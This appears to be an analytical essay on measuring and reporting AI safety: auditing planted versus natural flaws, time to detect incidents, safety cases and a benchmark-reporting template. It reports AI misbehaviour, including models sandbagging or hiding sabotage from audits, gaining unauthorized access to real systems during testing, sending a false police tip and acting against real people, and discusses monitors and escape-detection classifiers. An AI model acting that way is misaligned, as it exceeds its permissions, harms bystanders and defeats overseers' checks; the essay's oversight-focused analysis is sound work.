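Auditors want to find flaws that nobody planted, but planted ones may be easier or harder to detect. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained the same harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, into small models in seven ways. They adjusted the training so that each version showed its quirk about equally often. Tools that read a model's internal activity still found the quirk much more easily in some versions than in others. The quirk was often hardest to find when they had mixed it into a rerun of part of the model's original training, a method that is probably closer to how natural flaws arise.

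Planting a flaw can also damage the rest of the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, tested 80 published models that had been given a hidden decision rule. The models' chat quality had fallen to about 86% of the original model's, and their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original's. Retraining them with a different method largely fixed this. One of the nine detection tools then improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most, so the damage may have made the flaw harder to find.

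Natural flaws could differ in other ways. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model that decided for itself to sandbag might reveal this in its written reasoning, while their models had only learned to do badly. Such a model might also better resist attempts to bring out its full abilities.

The detection rate for planted flaws poorly predicts the rate for natural ones. It is more useful for identifying bad audits, since an audit that misses obvious planted sabotage is unlikely to catch subtle natural sabotage. A developer could test detection of natural flaws more directly by auditing old models with known ones, such as GPT-5.1's tendency to use its browser as a calculator. The auditors, whether people or AI systems, must not have already read about the flaw.

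An outside organization should choose the planted flaws if the results will be published, because a developer could raise its detection rate by planting easy ones.

### Time to detection and repair

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip ended up in spam. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, which the police called "unacceptable" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, 2026; The Business Times, *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...*, 2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

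A pass rate would not have recorded those two months, which matter because the harm from a continuing failure grows until someone notices. A fault that harms 10 people a day will harm 20 if the developer stops it after two days and 600 if that takes 60. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues more generally that safety depends on whether people can still see, contain and recover from a system's errors. The paper offers a framework rather than data, but the Philadelphia case illustrates its point well.

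A developer should report separately how long it took to detect a failure, to tell the people affected and to fix the cause. The two months in Philadelphia include both detecting the failure and telling people about it. Slow detection would call for better monitoring, while a delay in telling people after prompt detection would be a problem with the company's decisions.

The average time to detection can mislead because it leaves out failures that nobody has detected. Suppose a developer has had 100 failures and found 10 of them, each within a day. Its median detection time is at most one day. It then builds a better monitor, searches its old records and finds 50 more failures that are 60 days old. The median rises to 60 days, although the developer has become much better at finding failures.

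Staged failures would solve most of this problem. An outside tester could secretly insert 20 of them into a developer's systems and report how many the developer detected within an hour, a day and a month. Undetected failures would then count against the developer.

In July 2026, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* reported that some Anthropic models had gained unauthorized access to real systems because a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier built since then that looks for attempts to escape a test, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This should make such failures much faster to detect. Publishing the share of staged escape attempts that the classifier blocks would show how well it works.

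Faster repair is not always better. The AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest tests after its own AI agents acted against real people in a cybersecurity exercise, an incident it reported in August. By October 1 it had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It could have reported a shorter repair time by restarting the tests after the first of these changes.

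### Argued safety cases

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It includes a claim, the evidence for each step and, ideally, a description of what would defeat the argument. Readers can look for the weakest step, which they can't do with a score.

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) claim in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that there is a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models will act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. The argument covers only harm caused largely by the model's own actions, and excludes deliberate misuse by people and lesser problems such as flattery and cheating on programming tests (Anthropic, 2025).

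Part of the evidence was that Anthropic's audits had found no signs of sabotage in new models. This evidence would fail if the audits would have missed a saboteur, which Treutlein and colleagues later tested. Their result supports the evidence for models that sabotage openly, but leaves it much weaker for models that hide what they are doing.

In its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it does not believe that the model is good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence. This tells readers what would defeat the argument, but not how anyone would know that it had happened. A more testable version might be: "We will withdraw this conclusion if outside auditors miss more than one in ten models that we have trained to hide sabotage." (The one in ten is illustrative.)

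The main criticism of safety cases is that people usually write them to get something approved, so they look for evidence that supports the conclusion. Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) investigated a British military aircraft that caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. The aircraft had a safety case, but Haddon-Cave found that many people had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, which undermined the work on the case.

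AI safety cases can also overstate their evidence. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified in the changelog that red teamers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system. Readers of the first version could have thought the test covered much more than it did. The correction also supports using safety cases, because an entry that said only "monitoring: passed" would have contained no specific claim to correct.

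Kaur suggests a more mathematical check. If we know the most that each piece of evidence could change the odds, we can work out the most confidence that the whole case could justify. Suppose a reader starts with a 50% estimate of danger, and a case has two independent pieces of evidence, one that could divide the odds of danger by at most 2 and another that could divide them by at most 5. The reader's estimate shouldn't fall below about 9%, so a case that claimed to show a risk under 1% would be unsound. Kaur isn't confident that this would work for real safety cases, which mix numbers with qualitative arguments.

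An outside review is more practical for now. Anthropic gave METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, an unredacted copy of the 2025 report and the draft internal review. METR also received written answers and interviewed key employees (METR, 2025). It tried to mark each conclusion that depended on nonpublic evidence. A reviewer with this access can find omissions that readers of the public version can't, but readers still have to trust METR, which has to trust that Anthropic showed it what mattered.

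### Rewriting "no harmful outputs in 520 prompts"

Suppose a dashboard contains the line "no harmful outputs in 520 prompts". Kaur proposes a 22-field template that developers would complete for each kind of harm. The main fields for that line might look like this. The 520 prompts and zero failures come from the dashboard, and everything else is invented for illustration or calculated from invented values.

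| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Harm and threat | Usable instructions for forging a prescription, given to someone who asks directly |
| Procedure | Fixed list of single messages in English |
| Trial unit | One prompt, with one response each |
| Result | 0 failures in 520 trials |
| Similarity between prompts | 52 templates with 10 wordings each; correlation of 0.1 within a template |
| 95% upper bound, if prompts were independent | 0.57% |
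| 95% upper bound, allowing for similarity | 0.82% |
| Known bad model on the same prompts | 52 failures in 5,200 responses, or 1% |
| Acceptable model on the same prompts | 26 failures in 5,200 responses, or 0.5% |
| Strength of the clean result | Divides the odds that the model is unsafe by about 6 |
| Unfamiliar attacks | 14 failures in 200 trials |

The original line could lead readers to think that the model never helps with forgery. As calculated earlier, 520 clean and independent prompts would give a bound of 0.57% and divide the odds that the model is unsafe by about 14. Allowing for the similar wordings raises the bound to 0.82%, and the odds are then divided by only about 6. The developer can no longer say that the result divides the odds by ten, but it can still say that a model as bad as the known bad one would have less than a 5% chance of passing, since that chance is about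 2.6%.

The known bad model's failure rate matters just as much. If that model had failed only 10 times in 5,200 responses and the acceptable model 5 times, a clean result would divide the odds that the tested model is bad by only about 1.4, but the dashboard would show the same line.

The last row changes the picture most. A model that never fails direct requests but fails 7% of those with an unfamiliar disguise is safe from careless users and not from determined ones. The developer could fit the important parts into a few sentences:

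"The model gave no usable instructions in response to 520 direct requests for help forging a prescription. We are 95% confident that its failure rate on requests like these is below 0.82%. A model we know to be unsafe failed on 1% of these requests. When we disguised 200 requests in unfamiliar ways, our model failed 14 times."

If 520 prompts are too few to test for a rarer harm, Kaur wants the developer to say so and name the other evidence it relies on.

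A flaw in the template could make clean results look stronger than they are. Its formula for the effective sample size defines m as the number of responses to each prompt, but elsewhere in the paper m is the number of similar prompts in a cluster. In this example, a developer that followed the template literally would enter 1 for m and get an effective sample size of 520 instead of about 274. The template should include both the number of responses per prompt and the number of similar prompts per cluster.

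### The cost and risk of disclosing more

Kaur says that completing the template requires no data that developers don't already have. This is true of the number of prompts and failures, but many developers would need new tests to fill in the rows for the acceptable model and unfamiliar attacks. Those tests take little effort for a 520-prompt benchmark. Audits of planted flaws take much more. AISI's auditors had 240 person-hours for five models, not counting the work of making the models. It would be reasonable to expect the basic counts for every result and audits only for the most dangerous abilities.

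Publishing more could also help attackers. They can learn from FAR.AI's leaderboard which of four models is cheapest to break. But they could run that test themselves for $58, which most customers and officials would never do. Knowing that a model is expensive to break helps an attacker even less. Publishing working attacks is more dangerous, and developers can report effort and outcomes without doing that.

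Keeping prompts secret also protects the tests, since developers can train their models on any prompts that become public. Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep some test sets private. A tester could also publish a hash of its prompts before the test, as Anthropic does with unpublished software flaws. Once the prompts were no longer dangerous or useful, the tester could release them, and outsiders could confirm that nobody had swapped the difficult prompts for easy ones.

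Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that researchers still have no safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks. Without one, a tester who measures how easily a model breaks may have to either publish a dangerous detail or leave the developer unaware of it. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which finds jailbreaks for its leaderboard, so he knows the problem firsthand and has a stake in the solution.
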